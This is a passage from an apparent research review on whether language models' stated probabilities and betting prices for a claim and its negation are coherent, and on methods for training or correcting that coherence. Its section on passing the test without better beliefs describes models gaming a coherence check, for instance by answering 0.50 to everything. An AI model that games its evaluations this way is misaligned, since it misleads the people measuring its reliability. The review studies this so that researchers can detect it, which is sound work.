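A researcher who words A affirmatively and not-A negatively gets prices of 0.55 and 0.45. These add up to 1, so she would wrongly conclude that the model's belief in A is 0.55. If she swaps the wordings, she gets 0.49 for A and 0.51 for not-A, which also add up to 1 but make not-A look likelier. The effect of wording shows up only when she compares two wordings of the same side. If she worded both sides affirmatively, the total would be 1.06, and she might mistake the excess for a preference for the subject.

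### How the explanations differ

Seven explanations for a failure to add up predict different combinations of results.

| Explanation | Stated probabilities | Buying prices | Prices for draws with known odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent belief | Miss 1 | Miss 1 in the same direction | Add up to 1 |
| Risk aversion | Add up to 1 | Total less than 1 on every subject, but closer to 1 for small prizes | Equally low |
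| Dislike of betting | Add up to 1 | Total less than 1 on every subject, even for small prizes | Equally low |
| Source preference | Add up to 1 | Both high on some subjects, both low on others | Differ from the prices for at least some real claims |
| Agreement with whatever the question proposes | Total more than 1 | Total more than 1 if the model answers yes or no to offers | Total more than 1 |
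| Misread negation | Total more than 1 if A is likely, less than 1 if A is unlikely | Same pattern | Same pattern |
| Random noise | Fall on both sides of 1 | Fall on both sides of 1 | Fall on both sides of 1 |

Ambiguity aversion belongs in the row for source preference because it is a preference for betting on the urn over betting on real claims. Matching probabilities remove the effect of risk aversion. They also remove the effect of a dislike of betting, because the model bets whichever option it chooses.

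Misread negation has an unusual pattern because it depends on the belief itself. A model that overlooks the word "not" gives the same answer to both questions. If this happens in a share m of its answers about not-A, those answers average (1 − m)(1 − p) + mp, and the two sides total

1 + m(2p − 1).

Suppose m is 0.40. The total is then 1.24 for a claim with a probability of 0.80, 0.76 for a probability of 0.20, and only 1.02 for 0.52. A researcher who tests claims close to an even chance, or who averages over likely and unlikely claims, could therefore miss the problem almost entirely.

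A tendency to say "yes" is easy to confuse with source preference. If it adds b to the probability of "yes" on every question, the probabilities of the two sides add up to 1 + 2b, the same formula as for a liked subject. But a tendency to say "yes" should affect questions about an urn as much as questions about a weather station. It should also disappear when the researcher asks the model for a price instead of offering one for it to accept.

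### Known odds against unknown odds

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models Ellsberg's choice between a 50/50 urn and an urn with an unknown mixture. Each model chose an urn for a bet that paid $20 on red, then chose again for the same bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times and always chose the 50/50 urn for both colours. In the survey of human experiments described earlier, only slightly more than half of people on average showed ambiguity aversion.

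Several explanations don't fit these choices. Risk aversion and a dislike of betting should reduce the appeal of both urns equally, since both offer the same prize. Pessimism about red would make the unknown urn more attractive when betting on black. Random noise would not produce 400 identical pairs of choices. A bias toward yes or no doesn't fit either, because the models didn't have to answer yes or no, and neither does trouble with negation, because no question contained one.

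The order of the options is a more serious problem. The known urn came first in both questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have given the same answers. These models don't always choose the first option, since all four took a sure $500 when Bini and colleagues listed it after a coin toss for $1,000. But they might do so when the options seem equal in value. Both urn questions were also in the same prompt, so a model could have repeated its first answer for consistency. And the researchers used the standard textbook version of the problem, which probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

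*Sparks of Rationality* found a nearly complete preference for the known urn in most of the smaller open models it covered. The researchers avoided the problem of order by randomizing it, and they changed the prize from one trial to the next. They also measured attitudes to risk in one of these models, Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on. When the odds were known, the model switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble once the gamble had the higher average payoff. Risk aversion therefore can't explain why it avoided the unknown urn.

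But only red balls won, so the model may have suspected that the unknown urn held fewer of them. A bet on black would have tested this. Random ordering also helped reveal that another model, the instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B, was mostly following the order of the options, though it had seemed indifferent to ambiguity.

Bini and colleagues offered bets on both colours in a fixed order, while the other researchers varied the order but paid only on red. Together, the two experiments make ambiguity aversion the most plausible explanation, but neither establishes it for any one model. That would require offering the same model bets on both colours, in both orders, in separate conversations. The models tested were either early (released in 2023 and 2024) or fairly small, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

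### Misread negation and the habit of saying yes

Recent models still make mistakes with the word "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models ordinary questions and then, in separate queries, negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid would answer correctly. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

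The models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues traced the internal computations of four open models. Negation weakened the components that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthened others that favour an alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". If the original answer had strong support, the weakening was sometimes not enough, and the model repeated it.

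These rates shouldn't be used as the share m in the formula above. The questions asked for a name, and "What is not the capital of Spain?" is so odd that a model might treat it as a mistake. A question about the probability that rainfall will not exceed 50 millimetres is more natural, and it doesn't require the model to find an alternative answer.

Other results suggest that misread negation isn't the main cause of failures to add up. If models overlooked "not" more often when they were confident, totals would be furthest from 1 for claims with a probability near 0 or 1. Li and colleagues found that Jev's totals were closest to 1 for such claims. Potash also found median errors near zero in several recent models, which would be very unlikely if those models often overlooked negation. Misreading could still explain some failures, such as the pairs in which Qwen gave 0.95 to both sides.

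Yes-or-no questions introduce another bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 short problems about words such as "probably" and "might". In one problem, the model reads that Savir is probably going to be at a party and has to say whether it is true that he might be there. In the negated version, it has to say whether it is false that he might be there.

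For each model, the researchers calculated its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was yes and on questions whose correct answer was no, then took the lower of the two. This reveals a habit of favoring one answer, which average accuracy would hide. A model that always says yes gets half of a balanced test right, but its lower score is zero. Only nine of the 29 models scored above chance on both kinds of question. Some leaned strongly towards yes and others towards no.

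The table's row for agreement therefore needs a counterpart for models that tend to say no, whose totals would fall below 1. This tendency could partly explain why Qwen's token probabilities of "yes" for a claim and its negation totalled only 0.74, which corresponds to a b of −0.13 in the formula. A tendency to say no doesn't depend on the question's subject or require the word "not", which fits Li and colleagues' finding that Qwen's answers were too low even when the question simply named the other two labels.

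The form of the negation also mattered. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning. They mostly used pairs such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?" because "Is it not probable that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree. They also note that a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, which found GPT-5's numerical probabilities to be coherent, used a single fixed prompt format. A model may therefore give coherent numbers in one format and still change its yes-or-no answers when the wording changes. Most of the 29 models had open weights, and the closest to GPT-5 was the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, so how large this problem is in the leading models remains uncertain.

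### Order, framing and the words "buy" and "sell"

Some models also respond to features of a choice unrelated to negation. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like an agent that maximises its average payoff, and swapping the order of the gambles hardly changed their choices. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed their choices when the order changed.

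An order effect can look exactly like a source preference. Suppose a researcher always lists the ticket before the lottery with known odds, and the model tends to choose the first option. The lottery then needs a better chance of winning before the model will choose it, so the matching probabilities for A and not-A will both be too high, and their total will exceed 1 as if the model preferred bets on that subject. If the ticket always comes second, the total will fall below 1 as if the model avoided them. Varying the order removes the average effect, but an answer that depends on the order still isn't evidence of a preference.

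Ge and colleagues also found that conversational models were very sensitive to whether the amounts were gains or losses, while reasoning models were not. To count as consistent on their measure, a model that prefers one gamble when the amounts are gains must prefer the other when they are losses. An agent that maximises its average payoff would switch in this way, but an agent that dislikes risk in both cases would not, even though its preferences are stable. The results for order are therefore clearer evidence of a framing effect, since changing the order doesn't change the payoffs.

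In some trials, the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This changed the choices of conversational models greatly but those of reasoning models only moderately. The comparison comes close to testing whether models treat stated odds differently from odds they have to estimate. But a gamble with a 70% chance of winning may show 15 wins in a list of 20 payoffs, so a model could choose differently just because it reasonably estimated the chance at 75%.

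Ge and colleagues compared related open models, including a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics and a conversational version, and identified training in mathematical reasoning as the main difference between the groups. Bini and colleagues had earlier tested 12 models and found that the newer and larger ones gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. If that trend had continued, stated probabilities would add up more often while prices would still show human-like quirks. Reasoning models seem to have departed from that trend, at least for gambles with known odds.

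Even a reasoning model can give different prices depending on how a question is worded. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B priced everyday objects such as a mug and a notebook. It offered $7.89 on average for an object it didn't own but asked only $5.17 for one it had just received. People usually do the opposite and ask more for things they own. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote a fair price instead of one that favors them.

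The selling price fell to $3.84 when the prompt said that the model wanted to get rid of the object, and was $4.13 when the prompt described the object as a gift that somebody else wanted to buy. If ticket prices behaved the same way, buying prices would total too much and selling prices too little, whether or not the subject was familiar. Comparing these prices with those for an urn would show that the subject wasn't the cause.

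### Pleasant pictures

For a model to have a source preference, something must change what a ticket is worth to it without changing how likely it thinks the claim is. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, looked for this in eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. In each round, a model looked at a picture and described the events or memories the picture brought to mind. It then chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that would either gain or lose $10. Zheng told the models in the prompt that the picture was unrelated to the investment. After seeing how the stock had done, the model stated the probability that it was a good stock, which gains 75% of the time, rather than a bad one, which gains 25% of the time.

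If the model believes the stock is good with probability p, it should expect a gain with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. The stock's average payoff is then

10(0.25 + 0.5p) − 10(0.75 − 0.5p) = 10p − 5.

This is more than the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.80. The correct p depends on the stock's record. After n rounds with k gains, it is

1 / (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ).

The value of p is 0.75 when the stock has one more gain than loss and 0.90 when it has two more. A model maximizing its average payoff would therefore wait until the stock was two gains ahead.

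Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups, from the most negative to the most positive. Each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points but changed the stated probability by only 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Pictures related to financial markets had the largest effect, but pictures of sport and weather also had one. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models.

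The choices changed systematically with the pictures, which rules out random noise. A constant attitude to risk or betting can't explain the change either, although it might explain why the models bought so much stock. They chose stock 46% of the time when their average stated probability was 0.49, and in a version without pictures they still bought far more than their stated probabilities justified.

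A change in belief is harder to rule out. In the main experiment, the model chose an investment straight after describing the picture but output its probability only after it had received the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, pleasant pictures raised it by a small but detectable amount. Part of the apparent gap between belief and choice may therefore come from the timing of the questions.

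The stock is also a bet on only one side. Zheng could have offered a second stock that gained $10 whenever the first lost $10, and vice versa. If a pleasant picture made the model more willing to buy both stocks, the picture would have increased the model's taste for risky investments. If the picture raised demand for the first stock and lowered it for the second, the model would have become more optimistic about the first, whatever probability it stated.

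Training can have a similar effect. Zheng trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on invented good financial news and another on invented bad news. The first chose the stock 59% of the time and the second 34%. Positive and negative restaurant reviews produced a smaller gap, 51% against 42%. With the reviews, though, the model trained on positive ones also stated higher probabilities, so at least part of the gap came from its beliefs.

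The experiment makes it more plausible that an irrelevant association can change a price, but it doesn't test whether familiarity with a subject has that effect. A pleasant picture may evoke associations with success, but it gives the model no more information about the stock.

### Preferences borrowed from other people

Models can also pick up a preference from a few sentences about what other people like. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. In one version of the prompt, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then had to state their own preferences between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units, with an equal chance of either currency.

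When the sure amount was 10 units, the same as the lottery was certain to pay, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it in the popular currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was only 5 units, 17.0% did so, although it meant giving up half the money. The researchers swapped the names of the currencies in half of the sessions, so a built-in preference for one name can't explain the result.

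Following the crowd might be reasonable here, because a Tenit may be easier to spend or exchange if other people value it more. Yechiam and Tarabeih ruled out this reason in a second experiment, where people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make that choice, so it doesn't show which currency people prefer. The models still favoured Tenits by a similar margin, and GPT-4o's explanations showed that it had wrongly inferred a popular preference for Tenits in every session.

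This is evidence that a label can acquire value for a model without any change in the odds. Risk aversion doesn't explain the effect, because it depended on which currency was on offer, and the experiment had no negations or yes-or-no questions. But the effect came from a faulty inference about other people, not from anything the models knew about the currencies. The models also never had to judge whether a claim was true. To connect the result to additivity, a researcher could offer tickets on A and not-A that pay out in each currency. If the popular currency raised both prices by the same amount, the model would be valuing the prize more highly, not the claim. Using the same currency for every ticket avoids this problem.

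Some researchers use the term "source preference" to mean trust in where something comes from, which can cause confusion here. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models that searched for products, hotels and academic papers. The models favoured items from certain websites over equally suitable items from others. Ten models preferred Booking.com, for instance, and half avoided Expedia. In some pairs, the less suitable item came from a site the model preferred and the better item from a site it avoided. When a model selected only one item from such a pair, it took the less suitable one about two-thirds of the time.

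A model may favour a website because it believes the hotels there are better. If so, it should pay more for a ticket that pays out if one of those hotels satisfies its guests and less for a ticket that pays out if it doesn't, and the two prices can still add up to 1. A source preference, in the sense used for bets, would raise both prices. Song and colleagues found that giving models missing information about the items made them less biased towards particular websites, which suggests that the bias came partly from beliefs about quality.

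### Does a learned habit count as a preference?

A model that chooses the known urn may be repeating discussions of Ellsberg's problem from its training data. Descriptions of human biases can strengthen the same biases in models. Bini and colleagues instructed models to behave as rational investors and, in some trials, also warned them about human mistakes with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings. The summary reduced the share of rational answers to questions about gambles by 29 percentage points, apparently by encouraging the mistakes it described.

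Yechiam and Tarabeih found a similar effect with scientific abstracts. They measured loss aversion as the weight a model gives to a loss compared with an equal gain. GPT-4o's loss aversion was 1.09 without an abstract, 1.79 after an abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after one reporting very little. But the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so it may have been following instructions when it imitated the people in the study. The experiment with currencies is better evidence of borrowed preferences because the researchers asked the model for its own preferences.

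A habit's origin doesn't determine whether it is a preference. People also learn tastes from other people and from books, and economists usually infer preferences from choices without asking how they arose. It matters more whether the habit is stable enough to predict choices in new situations. By that standard, a model that tends to pick the first option doesn't prefer the item listed there, because it will tend to pick the other item when the two change places. The liking for Tenits has one mark of a preference, since fewer models acted on it when doing so meant giving up more. But it depends on a few sentences in the prompt, so a researcher can learn little from it about what the model would choose without them.

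Ambiguity aversion has not yet passed a test of this kind. Giving the same answer to the same prompt 100 times shows that a response is reliable, but not that it extends to other problems. A researcher could reduce the number of winning balls in the known urn from 50 to 45, then 40, to see how much of its chance of winning the model would give up to avoid the unknown one, and then repeat the test with rainfall records or share prices instead of urns. A model with a general aversion to unknown odds should switch to them at about the same point each time, while a model that has only learned the answer to a famous puzzle should stop preferring known odds once it no longer recognises the puzzle.

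Yang and Yao's two-draw bet, in which the 50/50 urn is the riskier choice, would be another good test. A risk-neutral model should be indifferent between the urns. If such a model chose the 50/50 urn every time, its choice would probably come from a learned association with known odds rather than from the possible winnings.

The difference also affects how far a researcher can correct a model's prices. If the extra value c is the same for every ticket on a subject, she can remove it and recover the belief with the formula (1 + x − y) / 2, wherever the preference came from. If the model adds extra value only for certain wordings, c may differ between the two sides. In the second invented example, someone who asked only for the affirmative price of A and the negative price of not-A would calculate a belief of 0.55 instead of the model's actual belief of 0.52.

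## Can models be made to price both sides coherently?

Researchers can make a model's numbers for A and not-A add up to 1, either by correcting them afterwards or by training the model. Getting the model to act on coherent numbers is harder. No published experiment seems to have trained a model to name coherent prices for a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A, so the evidence comes from work on stated probabilities, token probabilities and decisions.

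### Dividing by the sum

The simplest fix, called renormalisation, divides each number by the sum of the two. If a model gives 0.62 for A and 0.48 for not-A, the sum is 1.10, and the corrected numbers are about 0.56 and 0.44. These add up to 1, but the researcher still can't tell which original number was wrong. The pair should have been 0.62 and 0.38 if the first number was right, or 0.52 and 0.48 if the second was. Renormalisation also hides the worst conflicts. A model that gives 0.95 to both sides ends up with 0.50 and 0.50, the same pair as a model that was uncertain and gave 0.50 to each side from the start.

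The correction can even make the forecasts less accurate. Subtracting half of the excess from each number, the method described earlier, always lowers the average squared error. Dividing takes more from the larger number, which does harm if the larger number was on the right side:

| Average squared error | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.62 and 0.48 | 0.187 | 0.327 |
| Subtracting half the excess: 0.57 and 0.43 | 0.185 | 0.325 |
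| Dividing by the sum: 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.190 | 0.318 |

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) renormalised the answers of a small open model, Gemma-2-9b, to questions about dice. On 480 test questions, the average distance from 1 of the two sides' summed probabilities fell from 0.137 to 0.002. The average squared error rose from 0.093 to 0.101, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

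Renormalisation also leaves the model itself unchanged. The model that gave 0.48 for not-A may still buy that ticket at 47 cents the next time someone offers it. A developer could protect the whole system from this particular Dutch book by adding a program that collects both prices from the model and trades only at the corrected ones. But the correction may raise prices that were low for a good reason. Buying prices of 0.55 and 0.33 become 0.625 and 0.375, so the program would pay more for each ticket than the model would. If the model set low prices because the evidence was thin, the program removes that caution without correcting any mistake.

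### Training a model to act on its own beliefs

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned six small open models, which means they trained the models further on chosen examples. The examples came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures.

In one case, a model reads about a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses, and it estimates the probability that the student will drop out. It then decides whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability is at least

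100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091.

The researchers worded each decision in eight ways that all imply this threshold without stating it. In the betting version, the model can stake 100 to win 1,000 if the student drops out. In the trading version, it can buy a contract with the same gains and losses. Other versions describe an insurance policy, a choice between a flat fee and a fee that depends on the result, or only how much worse one mistake is than the other.

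This design separates errors in belief from errors in action. Suppose a model estimates the student's risk at 0.05 when the prompt contains only the evidence. If its estimate rises to 0.20 when the prompt also mentions payoffs, its belief has changed although the evidence hasn't. If its estimate stays at 0.05 but it takes the bet, the error is in its action. A model that estimates 0.20 and takes the bet has made only the error in belief, because the bet is a good one at 0.20.

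Yamin and colleagues built each training example from the average of five probabilities stated by the untrained model and the best action at that average. They never used the real outcomes, so the models learned nothing new about which students drop out. They trained some copies to give short answers and others to write out the calculation. They trained each copy on only six of the eight versions and 15 of the 20 datasets. In the hardest tests, they withheld a whole class of versions from training, such as both betting and trading, so the model had never trained on anything similar.

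| | Before training | After, familiar versions | After, unfamiliar class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that contradict the stated belief, short answers | About 25–50% | Lower for all six models | 16–43% |
| Actions that contradict the stated belief, written calculations (the three models that started best) | 5–8% | Under 2% | Worse than before for two of the three |
| Shift in belief when payoffs appear, short answers | 0.16–0.24 | 0.02–0.12 | At most 0.02 higher than for familiar versions |

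The models learned to keep their beliefs stable, and this carried over to new descriptions of the payoffs. It carried over less well to new subjects, where their beliefs shifted two to three times as much as on familiar ones. With short answers, by contrast, skill in choosing the right action transferred almost fully to new subjects but only partly to new descriptions of the payoffs. A developer who trains a model on insurance decisions therefore can't assume that it will handle tickets correctly.

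Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs in some prompts with an irrelevant sentence. Before training, models giving short answers correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of cases. Training raised this to 85–99.7%. The same skill matters for pricing, because a ticket has no correct price if its payout isn't stated.

The bets and contracts all paid out if the event happened, so the experiment doesn't test additivity. The training could make an incoherent model easier to exploit. Suppose a model believes A to degree 0.62 and not-A to degree 0.48. If it learns to act faithfully on both beliefs, it will buy a ticket that pays $1 on A for 60 cents and, in another conversation, one that pays $1 on not-A for 46 cents, paying $1.06 in total for a guaranteed $1. A model that acted less faithfully on its beliefs might have turned down one of the tickets.

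### Turning a Dutch book into a penalty

Andrews proposes penalising incoherence directly during training. The proposal uses representation theorems, under which behaviour follows certain rules if and only if some set of beliefs or preferences could explain it. One of these is de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities avoids every Dutch book if and only if it is coherent. A developer can therefore use the largest guaranteed profit, the measure described earlier, as the penalty without knowing which claims are true. Because the theorem works in both directions, a penalty of zero means no other test of the same answers could find an incoherence.

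For 0.62 and 0.48, the penalty is 0.05. The model can reduce it to zero by lowering either number, so the penalty, like renormalisation, contains no information about which one was wrong.

Andrews describes similar penalties for choices, including one that uses Echenique and Saito's theorem about dividing a budget between tickets. In the earlier example, an agent with $50 bought 50 tickets on each side, then bought 70 on A and 20 on not-A once A cost more than not-A. The conflict depends on both 70 being more than 50 and 50 being more than 20, so it disappears if the test excludes pairs of amounts in which the smaller is at least 50/70 of the larger. The penalty is therefore 1 − 50/70, or about 0.29.

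Developers would have to decide which rules to enforce. Andrews points out that the strictest theorems rule out ambiguity aversion, which some people might want in a system facing real uncertainty, and that weaker theorems allow it. The proposal also includes asking the same question in several wordings, so the penalty covers conflicts between them. Andrews doesn't report any training experiments.

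Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, presents a theory and a series of experiments. Checking whether a large set of probabilities for logically connected claims is coherent can take an impractical amount of computation, so Dragonevskiy limits the trader to small sets of bets. With two bets, the trader can exploit inconsistent prices on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats. With three, it can exploit inconsistent prices on claims such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". A computer can check all such sets quickly, but a model that no two-bet trader can exploit may still lose to a three-bet trader.

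Another part of the theory explains how ordinary training on text could produce conflicting answers. Imagine that half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts A, and half from an author who denies it. Their writing styles identify them correctly 70% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give A a probability of 0.70 when the question is in the first author's style and 0.30 when it is in the second's. If a researcher asks about A in the first style and not-A in the second, she gets 0.70 both times, a total of 1.40. More data won't help, because both numbers are correct predictions of what the authors would write. The proof applies to an idealised collection of text, so it doesn't show how much of the incoherence in real models has this cause.

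Dragonevskiy's experiments use token probabilities. Before any training, the median guaranteed profit across several kinds of small sets of claims was below 0.03 for all four models tested, which was negligible by the standard set in advance. Coherence was weaker for pairs made up of a claim and its negation. On English questions, the median profit from these pairs ranged from 0.001 to 0.165, and the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by twice the profit.

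In the first training experiment, some copies of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B were trained only to answer factual questions, while others also received a penalty equal to the trader's profit. On new claims and their negations, the trader's median profit was 0.237 for the original model, 0.331 for the copies trained only on facts, and 0.003 for those with the penalty. But two of the four penalised runs guessed on questions that required a chain of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found that training had gone wrong when a model either answered 0.50 to everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

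A second experiment added an accuracy term. The model now learned to minimise

loss on factual questions + λ × trader's profit + μ × (p − t)²,

where λ and μ set the weight of each part, p is the model's probability for a claim, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

| | Original model | Facts only | Facts, penalty and accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from a claim and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
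| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of reasoning | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs with all three parts met the standard for stability. The accuracy term may not explain the whole improvement, because Dragonevskiy had also begun to keep the best intermediate version of each run. The penalty doesn't explain the whole gain in coherence, because the accuracy term alone reduced the median profit to 0.118. A model that learns to give 1 to true claims and 0 to their negations will produce answers that add up to 1. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, one of four runs still collapsed to about 51% accuracy on facts. None of four later runs with different weights collapsed.

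*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, describes a similar method. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards and penalties, to penalise Dutch books that exploit four kinds of logical relationship. Models trained this way were more coherent than models trained to minimise the squared error of their confidence, including on problems unlike those in training. Training for coherence unsurprisingly produced more of it than training for accuracy did, and the comparison doesn't show that the models' confidence became more accurate.

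### Applying the rule inside the model

Researchers have also applied the negation rule to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average for each kind of statement from its activations, so that the words "yes" and "no" would not reveal which answer a statement gave. Then they trained a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a number between 0 and 1.

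If the probe gives p₊ to the yes statement and p₋ to the no statement, its loss is

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first part of the probe's training loss penalises pairs of answers that don't add up to 1. The second part penalises the probe unless one of the answers is close to 0, which stops it from giving 0.50 to everything. A pair of 0.50 and 0.50 has a loss of 0.25, while a pair of 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025. The probe is trained without access to the correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, its answers were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own.

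Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that truth is only one of many things such a probe could find. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two numbers add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is at its minimum of zero. A simple probe may not be able to read every such property from the activations, but the problem did arise in experiments. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the probe often learned to detect which word they had added. When they added a fictional character's opinion, it often learned to detect the opinion.

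Zhu and colleagues take a different approach. For each of 1,728 questions about dice and their exact complements, they recorded the activations from which the model would produce its first word of an answer. They trained a network to compress these activations into ten numbers and then reconstruct the originals. They also trained it to produce the activations for the complementary question after flipping the sign of the first number, z, and leaving the other nine alone. Nothing in this procedure uses the true probabilities. If the network succeeds, z should contain whatever differs between a question and its complement. Apart from a scaling factor, the researchers convert z to a probability with

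P = exp(z) / (1 + exp(z)).

Opposite values of z always produce probabilities that add up to 1. For example, a z of 0.5 gives about 0.62 and a z of −0.5 gives about 0.38. In a test, the network processes the two questions separately, and their z values may not be exact opposites.

| 480 test questions, Gemma-2-9b | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.093 |
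| Stated probabilities, renormalised | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Probabilities from activations | 0.038 | 0.101 |

The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate, and simple division did at least as well on both measures. The recovered and stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.90, which is less impressive because the researchers took the activations from the final layer, where the model's next word is already largely settled. They didn't test whether changing z would change the model's answers, which would be better evidence that the model uses z. The training treats z and −z alike, so a researcher needs some outside knowledge to decide which direction means "likely".

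### Passing the test without better beliefs

The main objection to training for additivity is that a model can learn to pass the test without improving its beliefs. It might turn every question about not-A into a question about A, answer that, and subtract the result from 1. Its two answers would then sum to 1 even if its estimate of A was poor. It could also answer 0.50 every time, as some of Dragonevskiy's models did.

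A calibration check won't catch a model that gives every statement the same probability. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error. This is especially easy with pairs of claims and negations, because exactly one statement in each pair is true. Half of the statements are therefore true, and a model that always says 0.50 is both perfectly additive and perfectly calibrated.

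The multiplication rule can expose a model that answers 0.50 to every question. Under this rule, the probability of A and B together must equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The model fails because 0.50 × 0.50 is 0.25. A model that always answers 1 passes this test, since 1 × 1 = 1, but fails additivity. Matta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that usually stated a confidence near 1. Its answers missed the multiplication rule by only 0.06 on average, but the sum of its confidences in competing answers to the same question, which should be 1, was off by about 5.

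No constant answer can pass both tests, but coherent beliefs can still be completely false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Only an accuracy term would penalise that forecaster.

The choice of accuracy term matters too. The second part of Burns and colleagues' loss penalises 0.50 even when the evidence is evenly balanced, so it rewards confidence whether or not the model knows the answer. Squared error instead favours 0.50 when a claim has an even chance of being true, with an expected error of 0.25, compared with 0.41 for stating 0.90. Dragonevskiy used squared error for claims with known answers and left out claims about invented people and things, for which 0.50 is often the honest answer.

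Comparing real and invented subjects can also show when a model's prices are coherent but don't reflect knowledge. The median profit a bettor could guarantee against the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was near zero across the small sets of bets, but the model was almost certain of nearly everything. Another small model, SmolLM3, was much more confident about real subjects than about invented ones, as a model that draws on knowledge should be.

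Testing a model on new wordings helps show whether it has learned more than how to respond to a particular phrase. Dragonevskiy trained a different model, Phi-3.5, with negations that used the Russian for "it is not the case that", then tested it with the Russian for "it is false that". On the new phrase, the median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for copies trained without the penalty. On the familiar phrase, it was below 0.0001. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the new phrase, but some depended on the exact words, and the test covered only one new phrase.

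Improved coherence would be more convincing if it weren't part of the training. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which models rewarded for correctly forecasting real events also became harder to exploit with Dutch books. The coherence test played no part in the rewards, so the models can't have improved by learning a trick aimed at it. There is also a theoretical case that coherence can improve accuracy. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that make models more accurate without being given correct answers. But it defines coherence as how well a model's responses across different contexts can be compressed and predicted from each other, so its argument doesn't show that training for additivity would have the same benefit.

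The strongest reply to the objection would be a test on actions that weren't part of the training. Yamin and colleagues come closest, since some of their models had to choose bets and contracts after training on neither. Nobody has yet tested whether models trained to give coherent probabilities, like Dragonevskiy's, also refuse the trades that would exploit them. Suppose training leaves a model's stated probability of A at 0.62 but lowers its stated probability of not-A from 0.48 to 0.38. A researcher could then offer it a ticket on not-A for 45 cents in a new conversation. If the model bought that ticket before training and still buys it afterwards, training has changed the number it states but not this bet. If it now refuses, and still buys tickets on A at 60 cents, training has also changed how it bets.

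## Would coherent prices show that a model has beliefs?

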